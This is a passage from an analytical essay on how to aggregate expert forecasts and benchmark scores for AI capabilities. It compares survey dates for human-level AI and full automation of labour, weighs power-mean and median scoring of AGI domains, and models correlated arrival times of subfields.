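ESPAI makes it possible to compare experts' forecasts of the whole with their forecasts of the parts, because it includes questions about both. In 2023 the pooled forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, 24 years after the survey. The respondents also forecast 39 narrower tasks. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* lists the six that they put more than ten years away:

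| Task | Years to a 50% chance, from 2023 |
| --- | --- |
| Work out the laws of a virtual world from experience in it | 12 |
| Replicate a machine-learning paper | 12 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 17 |
| Research and write a machine-learning paper | 19 |
| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 22 |
| Solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics | 27 |

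The last of these is forecast for about 2050, three years after HLMI. If HLMI includes solving such problems, the forecasts violate the inequality.

Three years is a small violation. About 250 people forecast each task, against 1,714 for HLMI, so the task's date could easily be off by a few years. HLMI also may not include this task. Hardly any human mathematician could solve a problem from a list of famous unsolved ones on demand, so a machine could be better than human workers at mathematics and still fail this task. But other differences in wording should make the task come earlier. A task counted as feasible if a well-funded lab could build a system for it within a year, even if the system cost no less than a person.

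The more serious difficulty is that the HLMI forecast is earlier than the forecasts for tasks it clearly includes would imply. Electricians install wiring and researchers write papers, so HLMI must include both. Suppose the six slowest tasks are independent and each has the same spread as the subfields in the ten-subfield example. The last-needed rule then puts the 50% date for all six about 50 years after the survey, around 2073. Including the other 33 tasks, each of which respondents expected within ten years, would add at most 15 years. If the tasks were instead perfectly correlated, the date would be about 2050. The spread is invented, and real tasks are surely neither independent nor perfectly correlated. But the HLMI forecast of 2047 is earlier than all of these dates, and the 39 tasks are only a small sample of what human workers do.

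The early end of the HLMI forecast looks odd for the same reason. The pooled curve reaches 10% in 2027, four years after the survey. To be consistent, respondents would have to give every required task, including wiring a house without help, at least a 10% chance of being achievable by AI by 2027.

Respondents' estimates of progress in their own areas also suggest that they did not treat HLMI as the point when the last area reaches human level. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the median projection from those estimates was 19 years for an area to reach human level, only five years before the 24-year date for HLMI. If the ten-subfield example is scaled to a median of 19 years, a date of 24 years corresponds to needing six or seven of the ten subfields. The comparison is rough because the projection relies on the flawed assumption of steady progress, but it suggests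 that people who read "every task" had something closer to "most tasks" in mind.

### Full automation of labor

FAOL should arrive at about the same time as HLMI. Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation. Yet the 2023 respondents gave FAOL a 50% chance of arriving by 2116, 69 years after their equivalent date for HLMI. The 2116 date easily passes the check against the individual tasks, but that check can only rule out dates that are too early.

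AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) records 1,714 answers for HLMI and 774 for FAOL, from separate groups. The survey team assigned respondents to the groups at random, and the gap between the two forecasts is far too large to come from one group happening to contain more optimists. But because nobody answered both questions, no individual gave contradictory answers, and we can't tell how many respondents would have noticed the conflict if they had seen both.

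Before forecasting FAOL, respondents forecast dates for four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and gave a date for it. The survey paper plots the dates for the first four occupations but doesn't give them as numbers. It plots truck driver and retail salesperson with the nearer milestones, and surgeon and AI researcher on a longer time scale with HLMI and FAOL.

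The gap has appeared in every survey in the series. The fourth survey ran in December 2024, and its results came out in September 2026. Portfolio reports that the 50% dates were 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for FAOL.

| Survey | 50% year, HLMI | 50% year, FAOL | Years away: HLMI, FAOL | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 45, 122 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 38, 142 | 3.7 |
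| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 24, 93 | 3.9 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 18, 74 | 4.1 |

(The journal version of the 2023 survey paper gives 2136 for FAOL in 2016.) The gap fell from 104 years in 2022 to 56 in 2024, but it grew slightly as a ratio, so respondents have moved both dates earlier without bringing them proportionally closer. The 2016 figure for FAOL is based on only 97 answers, so the jump between 2016 and 2022 is less reliable than the later stability.

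The 2024 survey drew 2,052 responses from 19,874 invitations, and 1,580 respondents remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake. According to Portfolio, the team thinks the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the sample came from. That could make both dates too late, but it doesn't explain why they are so far apart. The team again says that the reason is unclear and that differences in definition and wording may contribute.

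### Why the two forecasts differ

The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* considers several explanations. One is an instruction that appeared only in the HLMI question, to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Perhaps the FAOL respondents were allowing for wars and collapses. The answers that Adamczewski tabulates from people who filled in years allow a test of this:

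| Chance of the milestone | Median answer for HLMI | Median answer for FAOL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 5 years | 40 years |
| 50% | 20 years | 70 years |
| 90% | 50 years | 100 years |

The probability of HLMI reaches 50% by the twentieth year, but that of FAOL is only 10% in the fortieth. For disruption alone to explain this gap, its chance of preventing automation within forty years would have to be more than four in five. FAOL could then reach 90% by the hundredth year only if the disruption were temporary. The missing instruction may account for a little of the gap, but it can't be the main cause.

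Some people may also have read the FAOL question as asking when machines will actually take over every job, although both questions included the words "Think feasibility, not adoption". The survey team raises this possibility based on its experience testing the questions, and the medians fit it quite well. The FAOL median is 35 years later than the HLMI median for the 10% answer and 50 years later for each of the others, which is roughly what one would expect if people were adding a few decades for businesses to change.

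But the same numbers also fit the last-needed rule. In the ten-subfield example, the last subfield takes 5.4 times as long to arrive as a typical one at the 10% point, 3.3 times as long at the 50% point and 2.3 times as long at the 90% point. The corresponding ratios of FAOL to HLMI are 8, 3.5 and 2. This pattern would appear if the HLMI respondents pictured a typical task and the FAOL respondents pictured the last one. The answers are too round to distinguish this explanation from a delay for adoption.

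The team also suggests that people may think of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work. There is little support for this in the occupations that respondents named as among the last to be automated. The largest category was computing and mathematics (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77), healthcare (56), management (49) and the arts (39). Surgery and nursing are physical, but most of the list is desk work. AI researchers may know the difficulties of work like their own better than those of physical trades such as plumbing.

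### Thinking of examples first

The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. A respondent who has just thought about surgeons, and then tried to think of the hardest job to automate, is well placed to notice that FAOL can't arrive before that job is automated. No such questions lead up to the HLMI question.

The change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys is weak evidence that people did reason this way. Among respondents who filled in years, a trimmed mean (leaving out the most extreme answers) moved about 38 years earlier for FAOL and 32 years earlier for the last occupation that people named. HLMI moved by 12 years, retail salesperson by three or four, and truck driver hardly at all. FAOL seems to have followed the last occupation. But the 32-year estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 59 years, so the last occupation could have moved by the same amount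 as HLMI.

Psychologists have found related effects in other judgements. In *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel had people choose between bets on drawing coloured marbles from a bag. Most preferred betting on seven reds in a row from a bag with 90% red marbles, which succeeds only 48% of the time, to betting on a single draw from a bag with 50% red. People also preferred the single draw to betting on at least one red in seven draws from a bag with 10% red, which succeeds 52% of the time. They seemed to start from the chance of one draw and adjust too little for the other six. Seven successes in a row correspond to the last-needed rule, and at least one success to the first-success rule. The same habit would therefore make people too optimistic about tasks that AI needs together and too pessimistic about rival approaches.

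In Bar-Hillel's bets, though, people knew the chance of each draw and the number of draws. The HLMI question doesn't give the number of tasks or the chance that AI masters each one. A respondent may never break "every task" into parts, and so would not be misjudging a sequence.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found in *Support Theory* (1994) that people give an event a higher probability when its description spells out the different ways it can happen. For example, people give death from natural causes a lower probability than the sum of the probabilities they give to heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately. Thinking through occupations spells out the ways full automation can fail to happen by a certain year: there may still be no machine surgeon, no machine researcher, or no machine for whatever job the respondent named last. On their account, this should raise the probability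 respondents give to "not yet" and push FAOL later.

Spelling out the parts can also make forecasters overcorrect. Someone who has just named the hardest occupation in the world to automate may give it too much weight, or forget that machines able to replace every other occupation would probably be close to replacing that one too. So the effect explains why the FAOL forecast (2116) is later than the HLMI forecast (2047), but it doesn't show that the later forecast is better.

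The gap also bears on Hanson's argument for asking about subfields, since he expected people to give earlier dates when a question is broad and abstract. The HLMI and FAOL answers fit his view well, but the projections from respondents' own areas don't. They are the earliest of the three, even though the questions behind them are as concrete as any in the survey. Concreteness may matter less than whether a question makes people look for the task AI will master last.

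A future survey could test this with small changes to its questions. Half of the respondents who get the HLMI question could first name the task they expect machines to master last and forecast its date, and half of those who get the FAOL question could skip the occupations. If the HLMI forecast then moves towards 2100, or the FAOL forecast towards 2050, the examples are the main cause of the difference. If neither moves, the difference probably comes from the words "task" and "occupation".

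Until someone runs that test, it is hard to say what the two dates have in common. Adamczewski, who merged them, concedes that some readers would rather conclude that expert opinion is unstable than average the dates. But he points out that earlier analyses had already merged answers given in years with answers given as probabilities, which also differ a lot. This reply is fair if the two groups had the same event in mind. If the HLMI respondents were forecasting when AI would master most tasks and the FAOL respondents when it would master all of them, the merged date of 2073 doesn't forecast either event. An analyst who needs a date for the last task would do better to start from the slowest individual tasks, because it is clear what the experts were forecasting for those.

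## When strength in one subfield partly makes up for weakness in another

The first-success, k-of-n and last-needed rules all treat a subfield as either at human level or below it, but a system can partly work around many weaknesses. For example, a chatbot that forgets each conversation when it ends can still continue a project if the user pastes in notes from last time. Whether that is good enough depends on how bad its memory is and how good the rest of the system is, so the analyst needs to know each subfield's level of ability as well as the date it reaches human level. In the examples below, a score of 100 means human level.

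The subfield with the lowest score will usually have the latest date, so the last-needed rule uses the minimum score but the maximum date. Using the minimum date by mistake gives the first-success rule instead.

### The power mean

The power mean is a family of averages:

M_p = (Σ wᵢxᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

Here xᵢ is the score of subfield i and wᵢ is its weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The analyst raises each score to the power p, takes the weighted average, and raises the result to the power 1/p. The exponent p determines how much strength in one subfield makes up for weakness in another.

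Suppose nine subfields score 90 and one scores 10, all with equal weight. If p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean, 82. Strength fully compensates for weakness here, since a point gained in one subfield cancels a point lost in any other.

If p is −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals of the scores and then takes the reciprocal of that average. The nine reciprocals of 90 add up to 0.1, and the reciprocal of 10 is also 0.1, so the weak subfield adds as much to the sum as the other nine together. The ten reciprocals average 0.02, which gives a score of 50.

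The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the product of the scores, each raised to the power of its weight. In the example, that is 90^0.9 × 10^0.1, or about 72. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score, 10.

Economists describe the same scale with the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − p), which measures how easily one input can replace another. When two subfields have equal weights, a small gain in the weaker one counts (strong score/weak score)^(1/σ) times as much as the same gain in the stronger one.

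| Average | p | σ | Nine at 90, one at 10 | Value of a point in the weak subfield, in strong-subfield points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | Infinite | 82 | 1 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 1 | 72 | 9 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 0.5 | 50 | 81 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 0 | 10 | Only the weak subfield counts |

Exponents above 1 reward imbalance. At the far end of that range is the highest score, the counterpart of the first-success rule.

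If nine subfields score 90 and one scores 10, the median is 90, the same as the highest score. If six score 10 and four score 90, the median is 10, the same as the lowest. No single exponent produces both results, so the median isn't a power mean. It depends on how many subfields are behind but not on how far behind they are. If the weak subfield in the first example improves from 10 to 80, the harmonic mean rises from 50 to 89, but the median stays at 90.

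### From scores back to dates

The analyst gets a date from a power mean by projecting each score forward, calculating the mean for every future year, and finding the year it reaches the chosen threshold. Suppose all ten subfields gain two points a year, and scores can go above 100 when AI is better than people.

| Summary of the ten scores | Years until it reaches 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Median | 5 |
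| Arithmetic mean | 9 |
| Geometric mean | 11.5 |
| Harmonic mean | 15 |
| Minimum | 45 |

The median reaches human level after five years, when the weak subfield is still at 20. The averages in the middle of the table reach 100 before the weak subfield does because the other nine have passed human level and make up for it. How much they can make up for depends on the exponent. If the weak subfield stayed at 10 forever, the arithmetic mean would reach 100 once the other nine had reached 110, and the geometric mean once they had reached 129. The harmonic mean would stay below 100 however good the other nine became.

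Many tests have a maximum score of 100. With that cap, any power mean with a finite exponent reaches 100 only when every subfield has, which takes 45 years in this example, while the median still gives five. So if the threshold is full human level, all of these averages give the same date as the last-needed rule, and the choice of exponent affects only the scores before then.

### Weak links in economics

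Economists use this function to study what happens when machines take over some tasks and people keep the rest. The scores represent the amounts of work done on each task, and the power mean represents total output. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this approach to AI in 2019. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that the 2019 work emphasised that bottlenecks may limit the effect of automation on growth, but also found that growth could explode if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas.

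Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity of 0.3, which corresponds to an exponent of about −2.3. They call tasks with an elasticity below 1 "weak links" because total output stays finite even if output of every task but one is unlimited. In the example with nine subfields at 90 and one at 10, an elasticity of 0.3 gives a score of 26. Raising the nine strong subfields from 90 to infinity would increase the score only to about 27. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of matrix inversion, which computers do very quickly, although people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

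The 0.3 is a baseline assumption based on estimates of a related quantity, the elasticity between capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a meta-analysis in which Gechert and colleagues argue for a mean of 0.3, along with estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 by Young and 0.5 to 0.7 by Oberfield and Raval. In the nine-and-one example, values from 0.3 to 0.7 give scores from 26 to 64.

Even these figures are upper limits for the elasticity between tasks. When machines become cheaper, firms also give them tasks that people used to do, so capital replaces labour more easily than one task replaces another. The elasticity between tasks could be well below 0.3. At 0.1, the nine-and-one score would be 13.

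Jones and Tonetti's other evidence is the share of American business income that goes to computers. If the elasticity is below 1, an input's share of income shrinks when it becomes much more plentiful, because its value per unit falls by more than its quantity rises. Since 2000 the computer share has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%, despite an enormous increase in computing power. But it rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, when computers were also improving fast. The model allows for this rise, because giving computers new tasks raises their share while improving them at their old tasks lowers it. So the later decline is decent evidence that the elasticity is below 1, but it doesn't establish how far below.

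Jones and Tonetti calculate that 87% of the productivity growth in American business up to 2023 would not have happened if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950. Improving the machines that did the old tasks would have contributed little by itself. The calculation relies on the assumed elasticity and on a list of automated tasks that they compiled by querying ChatGPT, which they call a "heroic measurement".

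If AI continues the historical pattern, growth is projected to reach only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, growth is projected to explode around 2060, and only once machines have taken over the last weak links.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI companies to these bottlenecks. McCluskey, who objected to Hanson's median, has also criticised the model. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on his Bayesian Investor blog, he expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario. He disagrees with Jones about how tightly growth will be constrained, but he attributes the difference between their forecasts to automation arriving earlier than Jones is willing to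 imagine. Two forecasters can therefore agree on the exponent but give very different dates if they expect the weakest scores to rise at different speeds.

Using the 0.3 from these papers to score AI would be a mistake, because the estimates concern factories, farms and offices, where people do whatever the machines can't. An AI with a poor memory can be very useful there if someone else remembers things for it. But the surveys' definition of HLMI requires unaided machines, and nobody has estimated how far vision can replace memory inside a single system. The economics still shows why an elasticity below 1 is plausible, and how much the answer can change within the range of respectable estimates.

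### Ten domains and one total

The best-known attempt to score AI across many abilities uses the arithmetic mean. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as an AI that matches a well-educated adult in both the breadth and the depth of cognitive skill. They take ten domains from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that shaped most modern intelligence tests, and give each domain 10% of the total. Their scores for two OpenAI models, converted to a scale of 0 to 100, are:

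| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 80 | 90 |
| Reading and writing | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 100 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 70 |
| Working memory | 20 | 40 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40 | 40 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 40 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 60 |
| Speed | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

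In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page for these results still listed only the two models. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a review the AGI Society published in September, compared OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra with many proposed tests of general intelligence and noted that nobody had directly evaluated it on several of the proposed dimensions. The table is still useful for comparing averages, but it is out of date as a guide to what AI can do.

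Other ways of averaging the same ten scores give very different totals. The last column shows the effect of giving GPT-5 one point out of ten for memory storage instead of none.

| Average | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with memory storage at 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean | 27 | 57 | 58 |
| Median | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 0 | 37 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 10 |

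GPT-5 is more than halfway to human level by the arithmetic mean, but its geometric mean is zero, solely because it scores zero on memory storage. The median is close to the arithmetic mean for both models only because their scores are spread fairly evenly. A system that scored 100 in nine domains and zero in memory storage would have an arithmetic mean of 90 and a median of 100.

Hendrycks and colleagues discuss almost the same case. They warn that a system with a total score of 90 but zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the full list of scores alongside the total. They also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, which is an argument for a lower exponent than the one they use.

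The total has still become a target for forecasts. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, a co-author of the definition, gives a 50% chance that some system will score at least 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A total of 95 requires at least 50 in every domain, and a system with a zero in any domain can't score more than 90. With nine domains at 100 and one at 50, the geometric mean is 93 and the harmonic mean is 91. The three averages converge as a system approaches full marks in every domain, and the choice of average also matters less if the domain scores rise together.

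### Fourati's stricter score

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain, and that the arithmetic mean hides failures that would cripple a system. Fourati doesn't settle on one exponent. The proposed score is the average of all the power means from p = −1 to p = 1, and it comes to 7 for GPT-4 and 24 for GPT-5. (Fourati puts GPT-5's arithmetic mean at 58, one point above the total in the table.)

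Averaging over exponents avoids an arbitrary choice of p, but the analyst still has to choose the range. Fourati considers exponents below −1 too harsh to be practical, because the result then barely changes unless the weakest domain improves. That is a reasonable ground for excluding them from a progress measure, but weak domains may still limit a system as severely as those exponents imply. Jones and Tonetti's exponent of −2.3 is well outside the range.

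The zero for memory storage also makes GPT-5's true geometric mean 0. To avoid this, Fourati replaces every zero with a floor of one millionth and reports a geometric mean of 16, which depends entirely on the floor. A floor of one hundredth would make it about 39, and a floor of one trillionth about 4. Fourati's averaged score depends much less on the floor, since removing it would lower the score only from 24 to about 22.

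It is still very sensitive to a weak domain with a score near zero. The extra point for memory storage in the table above would double it to about 48. Fourati tests a similar change, raising memory storage from 0 to 30, and interprets the large increase as a sign that fixing the worst weakness brings disproportionate gains. This may well be true of memory. But Hendrycks and colleagues designed their tests for people to grade and expect graders to disagree, so a single lenient grader could produce the same increase without any improvement in the model.

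Fourati also offers outside evidence from other benchmarks. GPT-5's score of 24 is closer than its arithmetic mean of 58 to the results of two versions of the model on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, about 18% and 10%. GPT-4's score of 7 is close to its 6% on a set of difficult reasoning problems. These comparisons are weak support because the percentage of puzzles a model solves depends on how hard the designers made them, and results on a slightly easier set could have matched the arithmetic mean instead. A better test would be whether Fourati's score predicts how well different models do at long, varied work, and does so better than the arithmetic mean.

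Using a single exponent also means assuming that every pair of domains can compensate for each other equally well. Hendrycks and colleagues describe two workarounds that suggest otherwise. Developers give models very long inputs to make up for the lack of lasting memory, and attach search tools to make up for unreliable recall. Both help, but long inputs take a lot of computation and stop being enough for work that needs days or weeks of accumulated context. So working memory can partly make up for weak memory storage, more easily in short tasks than in long ones, but no similar workaround lets mathematical ability make up for poor hearing.

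Economists handle this by nesting one average inside another. An analyst could take the arithmetic mean of the two memory scores, which is 20 for GPT-5, and then combine it with the other eight domain scores in a geometric mean. If the memory pair keeps its combined weight of 20%, the result is 49 instead of 0. This method treats the two kinds of memory as perfect substitutes, which is too generous for long projects. Still, it shows that an assumption about one pair of domains can matter as much as the exponent for all ten.

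### Keeping the scores apart

The OECD avoids the problem by not calculating a total. Its AI Capability Indicators use nine scales: language; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; critical thinking, including awareness of one's own thinking; memory, learning and knowledge; vision; handling objects; and robotic intelligence. Each scale has five levels, from problems that AI has already solved to performance that covers every aspect of the corresponding human ability. AI's rating on a scale is the highest level at which it performs robustly and reliably. Experts decide the ratings from test results and other evidence, and use their own judgement where no good tests exist.

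The published ratings date from November 2024, before GPT-5 was released. According to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, which summarized the technical report, AI was most mature in language, vision and data analysis, and lagged in social intelligence, creativity and physical interaction. The OECD planned its first update for early 2026.

An average of these levels would mean little, because the levels are ordered but the distances between them aren't defined. For example, if the levels count as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, level 3 on both of two scales averages 3, and so does level 2 on one and level 4 on the other. If each level counts double the one before (1, 2, 4, 8, 16), the first pair averages 4 and the second averages 5. The minimum is higher for the first pair under any numbering that keeps the order. The median of nine levels doesn't depend on the numbering either, which is an advantage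 for this kind of data, but it still assumes that level 3 in vision is comparable to level 3 in language.

The OECD suggests that level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence, which again applies the last-needed rule. But the OECD rates the best AI available for each ability, so nine specialist systems could together meet this benchmark, whereas the ten-domain total is the score of a single model.

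Someone who has to make a decision still needs to combine the scores, even when they are on separate scales. OECD (2026) compares the nine ratings with what particular occupations require, and notes that some jobs are more exposed to language systems and others to robotics. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that the comparison includes an AI Capability Gap Index. Starting from a job gives the analyst some basis for choosing weights, because it is easier to investigate how much vision matters to a surgeon than how much it matters to intelligence in general.

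### Weights

Equal weights are no more neutral than any other choice of weights. Reynolds (2025) points out in *From Checklists to Clusters* that a system that scores 90% for processing speed gets nine points towards its total even if it can't remember anything from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable.

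The effect of a weight depends on the exponent. Suppose the weak subfield in the nine-and-one example counts for 20% of the total instead of 10%. The arithmetic mean falls from 82 to 74, the geometric mean from 72 to 58, and the harmonic mean from 50 to 35. The minimum stays at 10 because it depends only on which subfields are on the list, not on their weights. An analyst who uses the minimum doesn't have to decide whether memory deserves 10% or 20%, but does have to be sure that memory belongs on the list. Dropping memory storage from GPT-5's list would raise the minimum from 0 to 30, but the arithmetic mean only from 57 to 63.

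### Where one subfield ends and the next begins

The two schemes divide the same abilities differently. Hendrycks and colleagues have separate domains for general knowledge, memory storage and memory retrieval, which together make up 30% of the total. The OECD puts knowledge, learning and memory on one of its nine scales. The OECD also has two scales for physical skills, which Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude, so a system that can't pick up a cup could still score 100% on their scheme. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a third taxonomy of cognitive abilities.

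Merging domains can hide a failure in one of them. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) groups eight of the ten domains into two components, roughly accumulated knowledge and fluid reasoning, and leaves out vision and hearing. Memory storage, where GPT-5 scores 0, goes into the knowledge component. If each component is the plain average of its domains, GPT-5 scores 66 on knowledge and 47 on reasoning. The geometric mean of these two scores is about 55, while the geometric mean of the original ten is 0.

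Splitting domains can have the opposite effect. When Fourati also calculates geometric means inside each domain, GPT-5's hearing score drops from about 60 to nearly 0, because the model has full marks for speech recognition but none for rhythm, musical judgement or telling speech sounds apart. Its reasoning score drops from 70 to 19, or to 5 if the parts count equally. With a low exponent, an analyst who keeps subdividing will eventually find something the system can't do at all, and the score will collapse. Human scores might collapse too, since many well-educated adults can't keep a beat.

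The median has a different problem with boundaries, which is easiest to see with dates. Suppose five subfields will reach human level in 10, 20, 30, 60 and 80 years. The median is 30. If the analyst splits the last subfield into three parts that will all arrive in 80 years, the list becomes 10, 20, 30, 60, 80, 80 and 80, and the median jumps to 60. The first arrival is still in 10 years and the last in 80. (The last date would move if the split revealed a slower part. If the three parts needed 60, 80 and 100 years, the last arrival would be in 100.)

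The remedy is to divide the old subfield's weight among its parts. Each of the original five subfields has a weight of 20%, so each of the three new parts gets a third of that. The weighted median is the date by which subfields with at least half of the total weight have arrived. The first two subfields make up 40% and the third brings the total to 60%, so the weighted median is 30 years, as it was before the split. Dividing the weight this way also leaves every power mean unchanged if the parts have equal scores. The method works only if the analyst fixes the weights of the broad subfields before deciding how finely to divide them. Otherwise, a subfield that attracts many specialists, and so has many named parts, will count for more than one that doesn't.

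## Whether subfields advance together

Most of the dates so far assume that subfields are independent, so that a delay in vision would not make a delay in translation more likely. But subfields share computers, money, researchers and methods, so whatever slows one may well slow the others. Even a good forecast for a single subfield contains no information about these links. Two analysts can therefore start from the same forecasts, apply the same aggregation rule and still get very different dates for AI as a whole if they make different assumptions about these links.

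### What separate forecasts leave open

Suppose five subfields each have a 90% chance of reaching human level by 2050. If they are independent, the chance that all five do is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%. If they are not, it can be anywhere from 50% to 90%. In 100 equally likely futures, each subfield misses the date in ten. If all five miss it in the same ten futures, the chance that all succeed is 90%. If each misses it in a different ten, at least one subfield fails in 50 futures, so the chance is 50%.

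The same limits came up with the last-needed rule: the chance of "all" can't exceed the smallest of the separate chances, or fall below 1 minus the sum of the chances that each subfield is missing. They belong to what mathematicians call the Fréchet bounds, after Maurice Fréchet, which also limit the chance that at least one subfield arrives. If p₁ to pₙ are the chances that the separate subfields arrive by some date, then

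max(p₁, …, pₙ) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ min(1, p₁ + … + pₙ)

These limits apply to the first-success rule, and for the five subfields they are 90% and 100%. For the k-of-n rule, if every subfield has the same chance p, the lower limit is (np − k + 1)/(n − k + 1) and the upper limit is np/k, with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. The median corresponds to at least three of the five subfields arriving, which has a chance between 83% and 100%.

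The ranges are much wider for middling probabilities. If ten subfields each have a 50% chance of arriving, the chance that all ten arrive could be anywhere from 0% to 50%, and the chance that at least one arrives could be anywhere from 50% to 100%.

The low end of the range for "all" requires the subfields to miss the date in different futures, as they might if they competed for the same researchers. This effect can't be strong across many subfields at once. If vision tends to be late when translation is early, and translation tends to be late when grasping is early, then vision and grasping will tend to be early together. If every pair among ten arrival times has the same correlation, that correlation can't be lower than −1/9. So for an AI that needs every subfield, assuming independence usually gives close to the lowest probability, and the open question is how far the true probability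 is above that.

### One shared factor

A one-factor model splits the uncertainty about each subfield into a part that all subfields share, such as future funding or the price of computing, and a part of its own. For the ten-subfield example, with a median of 30 years and a standard deviation of 0.8 in natural logs, the model is

ln Tᵢ = ln 30 + 0.8 × [√ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ) × Eᵢ]

Tᵢ is the number of years until subfield i reaches human level. Z is the term all subfields share, and Eᵢ is the subfield's own term. All of these terms are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. ρ is the correlation between any two subfields' log arrival times. Changing ρ doesn't alter any expert's forecast, because every subfield keeps its median of 30 years and its spread of 0.8.

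At a correlation of 0.5, the shared term and the subfield's own term each contribute a standard deviation of about 0.57. If Z is zero, the ten subfields behave like independent ones with a median of 30 years and a spread of 0.57. The first typically arrives after about 13 years and the last after about 70. If Z is one standard deviation on the fast side, every arrival time is multiplied by 0.57, so the first arrives after 7 years and the last after 40. If Z is one standard deviation on the slow side, the first arrives after 23 years and the last after 123.

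To get the overall forecast, the analyst averages over all values of Z:

P(all by t) = average over Z of {Φ[(x − √ρ × Z)/√(1 − ρ)]}ⁿ, where x = ln(t/30)/0.8

Φ gives the chance that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. Replacing Φ with 1 − Φ gives the chance that none has arrived. The resulting medians are 12.6 years for the first arrival and 71 years for the last.

The table repeats the calculation for other correlations. Its second column gives the chance that one subfield has arrived by year 30 given that another has, which is easier to judge than the correlation itself.

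| Correlation | Chance for one subfield, given another | First of ten | Eighth of ten | Last of ten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 9 years | 50 years | 99 years |
| 0.25 | 58% | 10 years | 47 years | 86 years |
| 0.5 | 67% | 13 years | 43 years | 71 years |
| 0.75 | 77% | 16 years | 39 years | 55 years |
| 0.9 | 86% | 20 years | 35 years | 44 years |
| 1 | 100% | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |

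If the arrival times are perfectly correlated, the first, median and last arrivals all come at 30 years, so the choice of aggregation rule doesn't matter. But the gap between first and last closes slowly as the correlation rises. Even at a correlation of 0.9, an AI that needs any one of the ten subfields arrives 24 years before an AI that needs all of them.

Correlation affects the chance of an early finish more than it affects the median. The chance that all ten subfields arrive within 30 years is one in 1,024 if they are independent, but one in eleven if the correlation is 0.5. At that correlation, all ten arrive in time only if the shared term speeds progress by more than any of the ten separate terms slows it. The eleven terms are interchangeable, so the shared term has a one-in-eleven chance of being the largest. The 10% date for the last subfield moves from 58 years to 31, while the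 90% date only moves from 190 to 167. An analyst who assumes independence will therefore be much too confident that an AI that needs all ten subfields is far away.

Using a single ρ for every pair of subfields is a simplification. Grasping probably has more in common with walking than with theorem proving, and a more careful model would add a factor shared only by related subfields.

### A common factor in benchmark scores

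Nobody can measure ρ directly, because each subfield will reach human level only once. Researchers have instead measured how closely scores on different benchmarks correlate across AI models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 language models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and performance in several languages. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that explains the most variation between models.

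The first component was a weighted average of all the scores, and it accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The top three components together accounted for about 97%. Within a family of models, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Those models are long out of date, but the pattern has appeared again in newer ones.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts models and benchmarks on one scale. A model's expected score follows an S-shaped curve that depends on the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty, so analysts can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind this work, uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

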